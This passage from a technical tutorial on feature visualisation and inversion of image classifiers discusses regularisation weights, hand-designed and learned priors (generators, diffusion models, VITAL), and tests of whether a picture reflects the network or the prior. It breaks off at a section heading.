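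Two details can trip up anyone reimplementing the method. The initial step size is a hundredth of the step that would bring a pixel from $B$ to zero under the range penalty alone:

$$\eta_0 = 0.01 \, \frac{B^2}{\alpha} \approx 10.7$$

This calculation omits the penalty's division by the number of pixels. For a 227 × 227 image, that division makes the true gradient 51,529 times smaller. A program that uses the penalty as printed should multiply the whole objective by the number of pixels before using this step size.

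The other detail concerns activation maximisation, where Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the activation by

$$Z = M\rho^2$$

Here $M$ is the unit's highest activation on the ImageNet validation photographs, and $\rho$ is the width of the image region that can affect the unit, which is 355 for AlexNet's class scores. The activation term is meant to equal one for the best photograph. Dividing by $M$ alone achieves this, but dividing by $\rho^2$ as well would reduce the term to about 1/126,000. Printing every term at the start of a run reveals both problems.

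$M$ can be a rough estimate. Suppose the activation is proportional to contrast and a pattern scores $A$ times $M$ at ordinary contrast. With $C = 1$, the best contrast $s$, as a multiple of ordinary contrast, maximises $As - s^2 - s^6$. It is 0.45 for $A = 1$, 1.06 for $A = 10$ and 1.74 for $A = 100$. A hundredfold error in scale therefore changes the contrast less than fourfold, because the range penalty is steep. The error affects texture more, since a larger activation term can outweigh the penalty on more fine detail.

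### The AlexNet inversion sweep

In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted all 20 layers of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet validation photographs. They kept the range weight fixed and raised the TV weight (with $\beta = 2$) from 0.5 to 5 to 50. The error is the distance between the representations of the reconstruction and the original, as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of two of the photographs. The table gives the average error for the convolutional layers (conv) and the fully connected layers (fc), where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The last layer, fc8, contains the class scores.

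| Layer | TV weight 0.5 | TV weight 5 | TV weight 50 | Weight they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| conv2 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 0.5 |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| conv4 | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 5 |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 50 |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 50 |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

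Increasing the weight a hundredfold adds about 31 percentage points to the error at conv1 but only about 3 at fc8. The error also varies much more between photographs at conv1, where the standard deviation at the highest weight is 17 points, compared with 1.3 at fc8.

At six of the 20 layers, including conv4, the error fell when the weight rose from 0.5 to 5. A heavier penalty cannot lower the error if each search finds the best image for its penalty, so at least some of the runs with the weaker penalty must have failed to find it. Some smoothing apparently makes the search easier, so it is worth including moderate weights in a sweep even when accuracy is the only aim.

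The last column shows that accuracy was not the only aim. At conv5 the chosen weight raised the error from 12.6 to 25.7 per cent. Mahendran and Vedaldi write that they could have tuned the weight on reconstruction error, but chose it partly by eye because they wanted the pictures to be visually meaningful. Reconstruction error alone was not enough to make this choice, because with a much weaker penalty the deep inversions stayed very accurate but barely resembled natural images.

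Their starting estimate for the TV weight also needed correcting. It assumes a typical difference between neighbouring pixels, for example 1 per cent of the pixel range. If we work back from their range weight and assume a range of 128 and an image 227 pixels square, a 1 per cent difference gives a TV weight of about 4,300, almost 90 times the largest value in the sweep. On the same assumptions, the steepness of 12.3 grey levels that they adopted in 2016 corresponds to a weight of about 47 at $C = 1$ and 0.47 at $C = 100$. The two papers therefore cover much the same range of smoothing, despite their different notation.

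### Why deep layers tolerate a strong prior

The first convolutional layer of AlexNet produces 290,400 numbers from an image of 154,587. Many of them depend directly on fine detail, so almost any smoothing changes them. There are only 1,000 class scores, so a very large set of images gives nearly the same scores, and the search can find a smooth one among them.

Two pixels are enough to show the difference. Let their true values be 10 and 6, and let the penalty be $\lambda$ times their squared difference. If a layer records both pixels, the best reconstruction keeps their average at 8 but shrinks the difference from 4 to

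$$d = \frac{4}{1 + 2\lambda}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5 reduces the difference from 2 to 0.36 and increases the squared error from 2 to 6.6. If a layer records only the average, two pixels at 8 match it perfectly, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Real deep layers keep some fine information, so their error rises as $\lambda$ increases, but much more slowly.

The same example shows why a low error doesn't prove that the picture is accurate. The second layer's reconstruction has no error even though it has lost the difference between the pixels, because the penalty alone determined that difference.

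### Checking the choice of weight

Because the error is not enough to choose the weight for deep layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi added other checks in 2016. One was whether AlexNet gave the reconstruction the same class as the original photograph. With a suitable $C$ for each layer, more than 80 per cent of reconstructions passed in most cases. But even visually odd inversions of deep layers passed, so this check is useful for ruling out settings that lose too much information, but not for choosing the one that looks best.

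For 24 photographs, they also repeated each inversion from 24 different starting images. The standard deviation of the error was about 0.02 or less, except at $C = 1$, where it was larger. Some of the variety among strongly regularised pictures may therefore come from searches that ended in poorer solutions. Recording the error of every run makes it possible to discard the poorer solutions before comparing pictures.

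Mahendran and Vedaldi also compared 100 photographs with their inversions by making histograms of how steeply brightness changed at each pixel and measuring how much the two overlapped. Weak regularisation gave the best match for shallow layers, and stronger regularisation was clearly better for intermediate ones. For the deepest layers, the strength made little difference.

This is fairly weak evidence of naturalness, because the smoothness penalty acts directly on the quantity in the histogram. The histogram also ignores arrangement, so a picture with its edges scattered at random could match a photograph's histogram perfectly. It gives the least guidance for the deepest layers, where the reconstruction error is also of little help.

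For those layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi relied on human judgement. They inverted four AlexNet layers (the first pooling layer, the third convolutional layer after its ReLU, the last pooling layer and the class scores) for 25 photographs at three regularisation strengths: none, $C = 100$ and $C = 1$. Thirteen people unfamiliar with this line of research each saw pairs of pictures made from the same photograph and layer at different strengths, and chose the one in each pair "whose content is more easily understood". Mahendran and Vedaldi randomised the order and discarded each person's first five votes as practice.

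People preferred at least some regularisation at every layer, and strong regularisation at very deep layers. The preference for regularisation is believable, given how poor unregularised pictures look, but the study was small and covered only inversion on one network. Its two regularised settings differ by a factor of 100, so the results do not show which strength between them is best. People were also asked about ease of understanding, and a penalty can make a picture easier to understand by removing something that the layer represents.

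### Searching several settings at once

Tuning one setting at a time becomes harder as regularisers are added, because the best amount of blur may depend on the amount of decay. Yosinski and colleagues had four regularisers with five settings in total: L2 decay, the width and frequency of a Gaussian blur, and two kinds of clipping that set unimportant pixels to zero, which represents the average ImageNet colour.

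They added clipping because decay and blur leave faint patterns all over the picture. Nearly every pixel has some gradient, so it drifts towards whatever raises the activation slightly. One kind of clipping removes the pixels with the shortest colour vectors. The other removes those that contribute least to the activation, with an estimate of each pixel's contribution from a linear approximation:

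$$\Big| \sum_{c} x_c \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_c} \Big|$$

where $c$ runs over the three colour channels. Measuring the contributions exactly would take one pass through the network for every pixel. The two kinds can disagree. In a single channel, a pixel at 50 with a gradient of 0.01 contributes 0.5, while a pixel at 5 with a gradient of 0.2 contributes 1. Clipping by size removes the second pixel first, and clipping by contribution removes the first.

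Yosinski and colleagues varied the strength of each regulariser alone, from none to strong. Too much of either kind of clipping made the pictures harder to interpret. They then tried 300 random combinations and chose four that complemented each other. A random search suits this problem because a full grid over five settings, with only four values each, would need $4^5 = 1{,}024$ runs.

| Combination | Decay per step | Blur width (every fourth step) | Clipped by size | Clipped by contribution |
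|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | none | 20% | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 90% |

Each combination uses two of the four regularisers. On the "gorilla" class, combination A produced a sparse set of important regions, B produced fine patterns and C produced coarser ones. Yosinski and colleagues considered C, which has no clipping, the best single choice and used it for most of their other pictures.

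They often learned more from looking at all four combinations together. This is good practice because a feature that appears under both B and C is less likely to be caused by the blur. However, they chose the combinations by eye and selected interpretable pictures for the other classes, so the published results show what the method can achieve but don't measure how often it succeeds.

The clipping percentage also determines how much of the picture is empty. At 90 per cent, each clipping step sets about nine-tenths of the pixels to zero, whether the unit responds to a small object or to a texture that fills the frame. A clipped pixel restarts from zero while the others keep the values they have built up over many steps, so regions that become strong early tend to stay strong.

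### A recent recipe for sparse-autoencoder features

For a sparse-autoencoder feature $l$ with activation $\phi_l$, the method in *SALVE* maximises

$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2} \lVert x \rVert^2 - \lambda_{TV}\, TV(x)$$

Here TV is the $\beta = 1$ version, computed separately for each colour channel. At every step the program pads the image by 16 pixels with the value 0.5, jitters it by 8 pixels, scales and rotates it at random, and crops the centre to 224×224. For a ResNet-18 feature that responds to golf balls, the image changes from noise to round shapes, and then to objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

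The description gives no values for the two weights, the ranges of scaling and rotation or the number of steps, although code is promised on publication. Until then, anyone repeating the method has to find the strengths independently, and normalisation gives a starting point. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1 and a feature reaches 10 on its best photograph. If pixel values typically lie 0.2 from mid-grey, their squared distances from it sum to about 6,000 over the image. If the typical steepness is 0.05, TV is about 7,500. Starting weights of $10/6{,}000 \approx 0.0017$ and $10/7{,}500 \approx 0.0013$ then make each weighted penalty about 10, the same as the activation. Both penalties are sums over pixels, so the weights need adjusting when the image size changes. Doubling the width and height, for example, roughly quadruples the L2 term.

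The L2 penalty in this example measures distance from mid-grey. If the stored pixels run from 0 to 1, as the padding value suggests, the formula as printed pulls the image towards black instead.

Each feature also needs its own reference activation. Halving an autoencoder's encoder weights and doubling its decoder weights leaves its reconstructions unchanged but halves every feature's activation, so the scale of the activations partly reflects how the autoencoder was trained. The features in *SALVE* can be negative. If a feature is strongly negative for the class it represents, maximising it pushes the image away from that class, so the search should minimise it instead.

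### Visible signs of a poor setting

The signs below can suggest which weight to change. They can also appear when the weights are set well, since a unit that detects wire mesh should produce a fine grid. Rerunning the search with only the suspected weight made ten times larger or smaller shows whether the sign depends on it.

| Constraint | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Range penalty or limit | Glaring colours, and contrast that keeps rising with more steps | A faint picture close to plain grey |
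| Smoothness penalty or blur | Static or checkerboards over the whole image | Soft blobs, washed-out edges and no texture |
| Jitter | Small, broken shapes and fine grids tied to pixel positions | Smeared detail and, for a single neuron, fading coarse shapes |
| Rotation and scaling | Fine static that a slight turn or change of size would disrupt | Stripes and textures that fade towards the edges |
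| Clipping small pixels to zero | Faint patterns across the background | Isolated fragments on a flat background |

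## What hand-designed priors cannot recover, and what learned priors change

When their strengths are well chosen, hand-designed priors bring out texture, edges, parts of objects and roughly the right colours. A picture for the "bell pepper" score may show shiny green skin, but often in several pieces scattered over the frame, and one for "ostrich" may show ostrich heads without bodies. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these methods effectively match only the local statistics of photographs. When they compared published methods in 2016, they also noticed that the background colours rarely changed from one class to the next.

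### The same spectrum without the objects

The Fourier transform of a greyscale photograph gives a magnitude and a phase for every wave. The magnitudes make up the photograph's spectrum, but most of the object structure is in the phases. If you keep the magnitudes, replace the phases with those of a random-noise image, and transform back, the new image has exactly the same spectrum as the photograph but looks like cloud. If you instead keep the phases and take the magnitudes from a different photograph, the outlines of the first one usually remain visible.

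Some hand-designed priors cannot distinguish the photograph from the cloud at all. For a row of $N$ pixels that wraps around at its ends, the sum of squared neighbouring differences is

$$\sum_n (x_{n+1} - x_n)^2 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k 4\sin^2(\omega_k/2)\, |X_k|^2$$

where $|X_k|$ is the magnitude of the wave with frequency $\omega_k$. The phases do not appear in this formula, and the sum of squared pixel values does not depend on them either. The L2 penalty and the $\beta = 2$ smoothness penalty are therefore the same for both images, whatever their strength.

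Total variation with $\beta = 1$ does depend on the phases. Take a row of eight pixels that contains one bright block, and shift the wave that repeats three times along the row by half a cycle:

| Row | Pixel values | Squared differences | Absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One wave shifted | 0.5, 1.21, 1.21, 0.5, 0.5, −0.21, −0.21, 0.5 | 2 | 2.83 |

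The TV penalty is 41 per cent higher for the second row, so it favours the clean block. But it measures only the contrast and length of edges. A flat, pepper-shaped patch has the same penalty as any other flat patch with the same contrast and outline length.

### Why parts repeat

Photographs in the "beacon" class typically show one lighthouse, but visualisations of the class show several, or pieces of several. A short calculation explains why a smoothness penalty does not prevent this. Suppose a fragment, such as an ostrich head, adds $a$ to the activation and $R$ to the penalty. The penalty compares only neighbouring pixels, so $k$ well-separated copies have a penalty of $kR$. If their contributions to the activation also add up, the objective is

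$$k\,(a - \lambda R)$$

If the bracket is positive, each added copy improves the objective until the canvas is full, and if it is negative, the best number of copies is zero, so no value of $\lambda$ makes exactly one copy the best choice. In a real network, the activation may level off as copies accumulate, which limits their number, but that limit depends on $\lambda$ and need not match the number of ostriches in a typical photograph.

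Nguyen and colleagues (2016) give a related explanation based on how the search works. Each gradient step strengthens the ostriches already in the image and also starts new fragments elsewhere, and the gradient provides no way to separate the two changes.

Repetition is therefore hard to interpret. The 2019 survey raises the question of whether the network has learned the whole pepper or only its distinctive skin. Scattered pieces could mean that the class score depends little on how the parts fit together, or that a search over individual pixels produces fragments more easily than a whole object. We cannot tell which is true using a prior that does not take arrangement into account.

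### Favouring the centre of the image

One remedy in the 2016 paper is to build in the assumption that the image has a single central object. The method uses the schedule of decreasing smoothness described in the earlier section on neighbouring pixels, and over the schedule's three phases the canvas also grows from 227 to 272 to 327 pixels across. The program still sends the network a random 227-pixel window at each step, but keeps the window's centre inside a small square in the middle of the canvas.

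Central pixels therefore receive more updates than those near the edge. If the window could move 10 pixels either way, for example, the outer 40 pixels on each side of the largest canvas would receive no gradient from the unit. A fourth phase sharpens the middle for 30 steps, using only the central 127×127 pixels of each gradient. A fifth phase lets the window move anywhere for 10 steps to even out the sharpness.

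The pictures had far fewer duplicate fragments, although the method does not guarantee a single object. They are easier to recognise, but a lone object in the middle is weak evidence of what the unit responds to, because the method favours that layout. The assumption of a single central object suits ImageNet, where photographs usually have one, but it would be misleading for a unit that responds to rows of fruit or a crowd.

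### Several preferred inputs, one picture

Some units respond to things that look nothing alike. The "grocery store" unit, for example, should respond strongly to both a shelf of vegetables and a shopfront seen from the car park. A single visualisation can show only one of these or an awkward mixture. Restarting the search may not help, because Erhan and colleagues found that different random starts usually led to the same picture.

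The second remedy in the 2016 paper is to start from averaged photographs instead of noise:

1. Collect photographs for the unit. For a class score, these are the roughly 1,300 training images of the class. For a hidden neuron, they are the 1,000 validation images that activate it most.
2. Record how a deep layer of the network responds to each photograph, and reduce this record to two numbers, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
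3. Divide the map into 10 groups.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group, and start a search from each average.

For "bell pepper", the searches produced a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones and green ones on the plant. For "movie theater", they produced rows of seats and the building's facade by day and by night. Some of the "bow tie" pictures showed cats wearing bow ties. The colours were more natural than before, and backgrounds such as water or blue sky became recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues judged these results by eye and picked many of the published examples by hand.

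The search starts from averages of photographs, so part of the result may come from those photographs. To test how much of the starting image survives, Nguyen and colleagues began some searches from blends of two photographs from different groups. The search usually produced one kind of image or the other rather than a mixture. It also changed details of the main subject, such as the number of ostriches, and turned a stuffed pepper into a whole one, so it does more than sharpen its starting image.

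Backgrounds are more doubtful, because the TV step leaves large flat areas almost unchanged, so a region that hardly affects the unit can keep the colour of the averaged photographs. For the "milk can" class, the centre-favouring method produced a can with no setting when it started without photographs, and a can on a table when it started from an average with a blurry brown surface. The table probably comes from both the starting image and the network.

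This matters for a dispute about what classifiers learn. Because classifiers can assign high confidence to unrecognisable images, researchers had concluded that they ignore the overall structure of objects and rely on a few local features. Nguyen and colleagues argue from their coherent pictures that the networks do learn overall structure and context. The pictures are good evidence that a coherent object can produce a high class score, but weaker evidence that the score *depends* on coherence, because the averaged photographs supplied an initial layout.

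The method also failed to separate the preferred inputs of some hidden neurons. One neuron in layer fc6 responded to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but the search always produced something like a turtle wearing goggles, wherever it started. For another fc6 neuron, it always produced a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds of heat map on the photographs, but could not tell whether the first neuron responds to many different things or to one shared feature, such as a goggle-shaped outline. A unit may therefore have more than one preferred input even if searches from different starting points produce similar pictures.

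### The most probable image and a typical one

Even for a unit with a single preferred input, one optimised picture may not be typical of the images that activate it. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace two biases to regularised optimisation itself. First, it returns only the peak of the distribution proportional to $e^{a(x) - \lambda R(x)}$, and in high dimensions the peak can be very different from a typical sample. Second, the regulariser stands in for the true distribution of natural images, so the picture reflects the choice of regulariser as well as what activates the unit. They give the example of excessive smoothness under total variation (TV).

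A linear unit shows how large the first effect can be. Let $a(x) = w \cdot x$, with $w$ of length 1, and let the prior give each of the 154,587 pixel values an independent Gaussian distribution with variance 1. If we multiply this prior by $e^{10a(x)}$, the result is a Gaussian with the same spread, centred on $10w$. The most probable image is $10w$ itself, which has length 10. A typical draw has length

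$$\sqrt{10^2 + 154{,}587} \approx 393$$

Both have an average activation of 10. The most probable image leaves out all the variation unrelated to the unit, which makes up almost all of a typical draw.

That omission can be useful, because someone who wants to know what raises the activation does not need a random background. But the single picture does not show how much the unit's preferred inputs can vary or what else usually appears with them. Drawing samples would show this only if the prior is good, since samples from the independent Gaussian above would look like static.

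### When the data are not photographs

Many of the facts behind the priors change when the images are brain scans. Scans have large dark backgrounds, and researchers often align them to a common template so that each position corresponds to the same part of the brain in everyone. Randomly shifting such an image can weaken a pattern whose position matters.

Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, added artificial lesions to scans so they would know what a network should have learned. From 136,080 two-dimensional slices, they made one dataset with soft-edged circular lesions and another with sharp-edged squares, altering about half the slices in each. Two small five-layer networks learned to detect the lesions, reaching balanced accuracies of 99.61 per cent for the circles and 99.35 per cent for the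 squares. A third network learned to predict a person's sex from 1,854 three-dimensional scans, with 92.22 per cent accuracy.

The visualisations recovered the artificial shapes. Square spots appeared in the second layer of the network trained on squares, and rectangles of various sizes filled the third-layer pictures. The network trained on circles produced rounder patterns with softer edges. Because the shapes were known in advance, this is good evidence that the method can recover simple local shapes outside photography. It is weaker evidence of how those shapes fit into a brain, and the repeated rectangles have no overall arrangement.

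The pictures from the sex classifier remained blurry and hard to interpret. Eitel and colleagues suggest that this network needed more training data. That is plausible, but the task also lacks a simple visible sign that a viewer could recognise, so the failure could come from the network, the prior or the viewer.

Eitel and colleagues' regularisation differed from the usual recipe in ways that affect the comparison. Their "jitter" randomly changes the brightness of the image instead of shifting it. They also applied most transformations only every 50th step of a 256-step run, or about five times. Rotation and translation left visible artefacts at the edges of the pictures, and one edge-preserving filter smoothed the pictures too much. They think the low pixel values in the background may be responsible.

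In *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019) studied three networks that mark tumours in scans. They used an L2 penalty, TV, shifts and rotations, plus a "style" regulariser that draws the picture towards the average input scan. Shifts of only two or three pixels reduced the fine noise and made shapes clearer. A stronger style regulariser made the picture more elliptical, like a brain. This outline is no evidence about the unit, because the regulariser pulls the search towards it. Natekar and colleagues say it is not clear that the shapes faithfully reflect what a filter detects.

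(Anyone reproducing the method should check two of their formulas. As printed, the objective adds the distance from the average scan, which would push the picture away from it. The TV formula also lacks absolute values or squares, so its differences mostly cancel out.)

### Searching through a generator

The style regulariser already takes information from data instead of a written rule. A learned prior takes this further. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced one such method in 2016, called deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). As the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes it, they first trained a generator $G$ to turn the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's fc6 layer back into the image that produced them. A second network learned to distinguish the generator's images from photographs, and the generator learned to make this difficult. The search then looks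 for a code $h$ instead of an image:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big[\, a(G(h)) - R(h) \,\big]$$

The gradient passes back through the network under study and then through the generator. Two hand-designed regularisers remain: a small L2 penalty on the code and limits on its values.

To first order, a small gradient step of size $\epsilon$ in $h$ changes the image by $\epsilon J J^\top g$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the generator and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the image. This has the same form as preconditioning with a matrix $M$, but $M$ was invertible, so every image remained reachable. The generator has only 4,096 inputs, so at any point the image can change in at most 4,096 of 154,587 independent directions, or 2.6 per cent. Directions that produce static are mostly missing, and the generator changes whole groups of pixels together. The best reachable image is therefore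 different from the best image overall.

The survey shows pictures from DGN-AM beside those from seven earlier methods, for classes that earlier papers had illustrated. It describes DGN-AM's colours as more natural and the overall structure as more realistic, but notes that this judgement is subjective. The DGN-AM pictures lacked variety and looked much like the nine photographs that activated each unit most. A later method increased the variety by adding a learned prior on the code and a little noise at each step.

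A generator trained on ImageNet could impose ordinary objects and colours on the picture for any unit. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on images with swapped colour channels. The pictures generated to maximise its class scores showed the swapped colours, although the generator had learned from ordinary images. The researchers also found that the generator could produce blurry and cut-up images. So it does not force every picture to look normal, but it may still have subtler effects, such as adding an object's usual surroundings.

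In one case, an object missing from the generator's images revealed an error in the network. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without birds. This suggested that the network would describe a bird even when none was present. They tested the prediction by removing the bird from a real photograph, and the network still described one.

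### Matching the activations of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object to generators because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Instead of using a generator, they choose reference images, such as 50 random photographs of a class, and search for an image that produces similar distributions of activations inside the network.

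For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions from largest to smallest, and averages the sorted lists over the reference images. It then changes the new image so that its own sorted list comes closer to this average. Suppose a channel has four positions and the reference average is 8, 2, 0, 0. An image with one strong response, 6, 1, 0, 0, has a mean squared error of

$$\frac{(6-8)^2 + (1-2)^2}{4} = 1.25$$

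An image with three copies of the feature (6, 5, 4, 0) has an error of 7.25, so this loss, unlike a smoothness penalty, directly discourages repetition. But sorting discards the positions, so 0, 6, 0, 1 also has an error of 1.25. Only the other channels and layers, which respond to larger patterns, constrain where the parts go. That fits the failures Görgün and colleagues report, which include complex spatial arrangements such as an ambulance.

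The VITAL paper compares its method with the 2017 Fourier method, with MACO, and with DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score and uses feature statistics. The table gives the results for ResNet50. The CLIP score measures how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, recognised the class.

| Measure | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
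| ResNet50 gives the right class | 21.3% | 29.4% | 100% | 99.9% | – |
| FID (lower is better) | 422.4 | 360.7 | 35.8 | 58.8 | – |
| CLIP gives the right class | 6.7% | 12.9% | 29.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |

DeepInversion has the better FID, but CLIP recognises VITAL's pictures more than twice as often. On one transformer, ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.2 per cent of VITAL's pictures and only 64.8 per cent of the photographs. The pictures are evidently good likenesses of their classes. (The Fourier runs used MACO's crops and noise, so they also isolate the effect of MACO's fixed spectrum. CLIP recognised MACO's pictures more often on all five networks, but FID was mixed.)

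An image can closely resemble a class without explaining the class score well. VITAL's standard loss for class scores compares activations only in earlier layers, not the score itself, so two networks that differ only in their output weights would give the same pictures. The 99.9 per cent accuracy shows that the matched activations are enough to produce the right class, but not which of them the score depends on.

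VITAL can multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, and does so by default for hidden neurons. When Görgün and colleagues tried this for the "agaric" class, a kind of mushroom, the picture showed only the cap and the colour of its spores. The picture made without relevance was easier to recognise because it showed more of the mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between ease of interpretation and faithfulness to the network's reasoning.

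The choice of reference images also affects the result. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class, the share of visualisations that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent. The network had not changed, so the difference came from the references. The drop did not show up in classification accuracy, as ResNet50 still classified 99.9 per cent correctly.

Reference photographs make it easier to separate the different inputs that a channel prefers. One channel of ResNet50 responded to burritos and to dogs' bodies, and another to mattresses and to race cars. VITAL grouped the image patches that activated each channel and produced a separate picture for each kind of input, whereas MACO had mixed them. Because it relies on the photographs, VITAL will not produce a separate picture for an input that is missing from the collection.

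For each of 90 hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues also measured the chance that a synthesised picture activates the neuron more strongly than a photograph picked at random from the 50 that activate it most. The score was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The two low scores are surprising, since the Fourier method and MACO maximise activation directly. Their searches may not have found strong solutions, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about their priors.

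In a study, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures higher than those from other methods and gave them labels closer to the true class. The median similarity between label and class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL, on a scale where an exact match is 1. But for hidden neurons, participants rated how well each picture matched photographs that activated the neuron. This task favours VITAL because it builds its pictures from the statistics of such photographs. A separate prediction test with 42 people showed smaller differences.

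### Guiding a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues replace the hand-designed prior with a diffusion model, and draw samples instead of looking for one best image. They look for the distribution closest to that of natural images whose average activation reaches a chosen level. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the solution is

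$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, $s$ is the unit's activation and $\beta$ is larger when the chosen level is higher. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the TV exponent.) The formula resembles the product of activation and prior in the first section, but $p$ now comes from a trained model.

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from noise and removing a little at each of many steps. At every step it can also estimate the finished image. EnergyDPS feeds this estimate to the network under study, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the current noisy image, and moves that image slightly along the gradient before the next step. Different starting noise gives different samples.

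Zhou and colleagues tested it on sparse-autoencoder-style features from DINOv3, a large vision network. They compared it with MACO and DiffExplainer, which controls a diffusion model by optimising its text prompt. They adjusted each method to reach about the same activation as the four best dataset examples. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, and the last row gives the average rating from four people on a scale from 1 to 4. All figures are for 100 features.

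| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating of clarity | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |

The raters saw four pictures at a time, without knowing the method, and described what they had in common. Two language models did the same, and also gave EnergyDPS the highest ratings. The descriptions agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods. These results are reasonable evidence that its pictures are clearer, though there were only four human raters and the two quality measures naturally favour a model trained to make good images. Raters could also agree on a wrong description, because they all see whatever the diffusion model has added. MACO's pictures activated the features as strongly as EnergyDPS's did.

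### The cost of realism

A learned prior can add things that a unit does not respond to. Suppose that in photographs the strength of a "beak" pattern and the strength of a "branch" pattern each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Let a unit respond only to the beak. Under a Gaussian prior with this correlation, multiplying by $e^{\beta s}$ raises the average strengths by

$$\beta \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \beta \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

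If the prior treats the beak and branch patterns as correlated, the branch appears at nine-tenths of the beak's strength, although the unit ignores the branch. If the prior treats them as independent, the branch does not change. The unit's average activation rises by the same amount in both cases, so measuring it cannot distinguish them. A realistic prior can therefore bring back the ambiguity of dataset examples, where a bird and its branch always appear together.

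Hand-designed priors distort pictures too, but their distortions are easier to work out. One can calculate how much a quadratic smoothness penalty weakens each frequency, and the penalty contains no information about objects such as branches. There is no comparably simple formula for what a diffusion model adds. But a picture that nobody can interpret is of little use, even if its distortions are easy to calculate. Participants in the study rated MACO's pictures for DINOv3 below 2 out of 4 on average.

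Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. In one experiment, they guided the diffusion model with both a DINOv3 feature and a score for how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. They raised the text score from 4.2 to 40.8 over four pictures while keeping the feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7, and the content of the pictures changed substantially. They present this as a warning against adding a text objective, but it also means that very different realistic pictures can activate the same feature about equally.

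## Testing whether the prior produced the picture

Very different pictures can activate a unit about equally, so anyone interpreting one has to work out which parts come from the network and which from the prior. In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi drew a bold inference from their inversions of AlexNet, but they also reported a result that limits it.

### "Just a sketch"

Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deepest layers contain little detail. The reconstruction of a flamingo photograph shows several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different positions and scales. They conclude that the network captures "just a sketch of the objects", which is evidently enough for classification. They also report that a much weaker regulariser still gives very accurate inversions, but these barely resemble natural images. Of the smoothness penalties they tried, the weakest gave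 the closest match at the class scores.

A sketch of a flamingo and an image close to static can produce nearly the same code, meaning the numbers recorded at the layer. An image can therefore have this code even if nobody can see a flamingo in it.

Even so, the outline in the sketch must have come from the code. The penalties contain no information about birds and the search starts from noise, so only the code distinguishes inverting a photograph of a flamingo from inverting any other photograph. Any feature of the result that varies reliably with the photograph is therefore evidence about the code.

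The same reasoning doesn't work for missing detail, because a smoothness penalty removes any detail the match doesn't require. A layer that discards detail and a layer that records it faintly can therefore give equally sparse pictures. At the class scores, the sketches' codes were off by 8.5 per cent of the average distance between the codes of two photographs. If changing the texture of the feathers moves the code by only 3 per cent of that distance, the search can leave the texture out and still count as accurate.

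The prior is less of a problem for claims that need only one example. In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deepest layers treat the original image and a collection of scrambled parts as equivalent. The network gives the scrambled image nearly the same code as the original, so it doesn't matter how much the prior helped to find it.

Claims about size are less safe. In the same paper, reconstructions from a deep layer of VGG-VD-16 made a monkey's eye about 20 per cent bigger and the patches of an abstract painting about 70 per cent bigger. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that this network is biased towards large objects because it represents fine detail well. But enlarging a smooth pattern by a factor $s$ divides the squared differences between neighbouring pixels by $s^2$, so the smoothness penalty falls by 31 per cent for the eye and 65 per cent for the patches. A network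 whose response barely changes with scale would therefore give the same result, because the larger version has a lower penalty. Repeating the inversion with a weaker penalty would help to distinguish these explanations, since the enlargement should shrink if the penalty is responsible.

### The green regions

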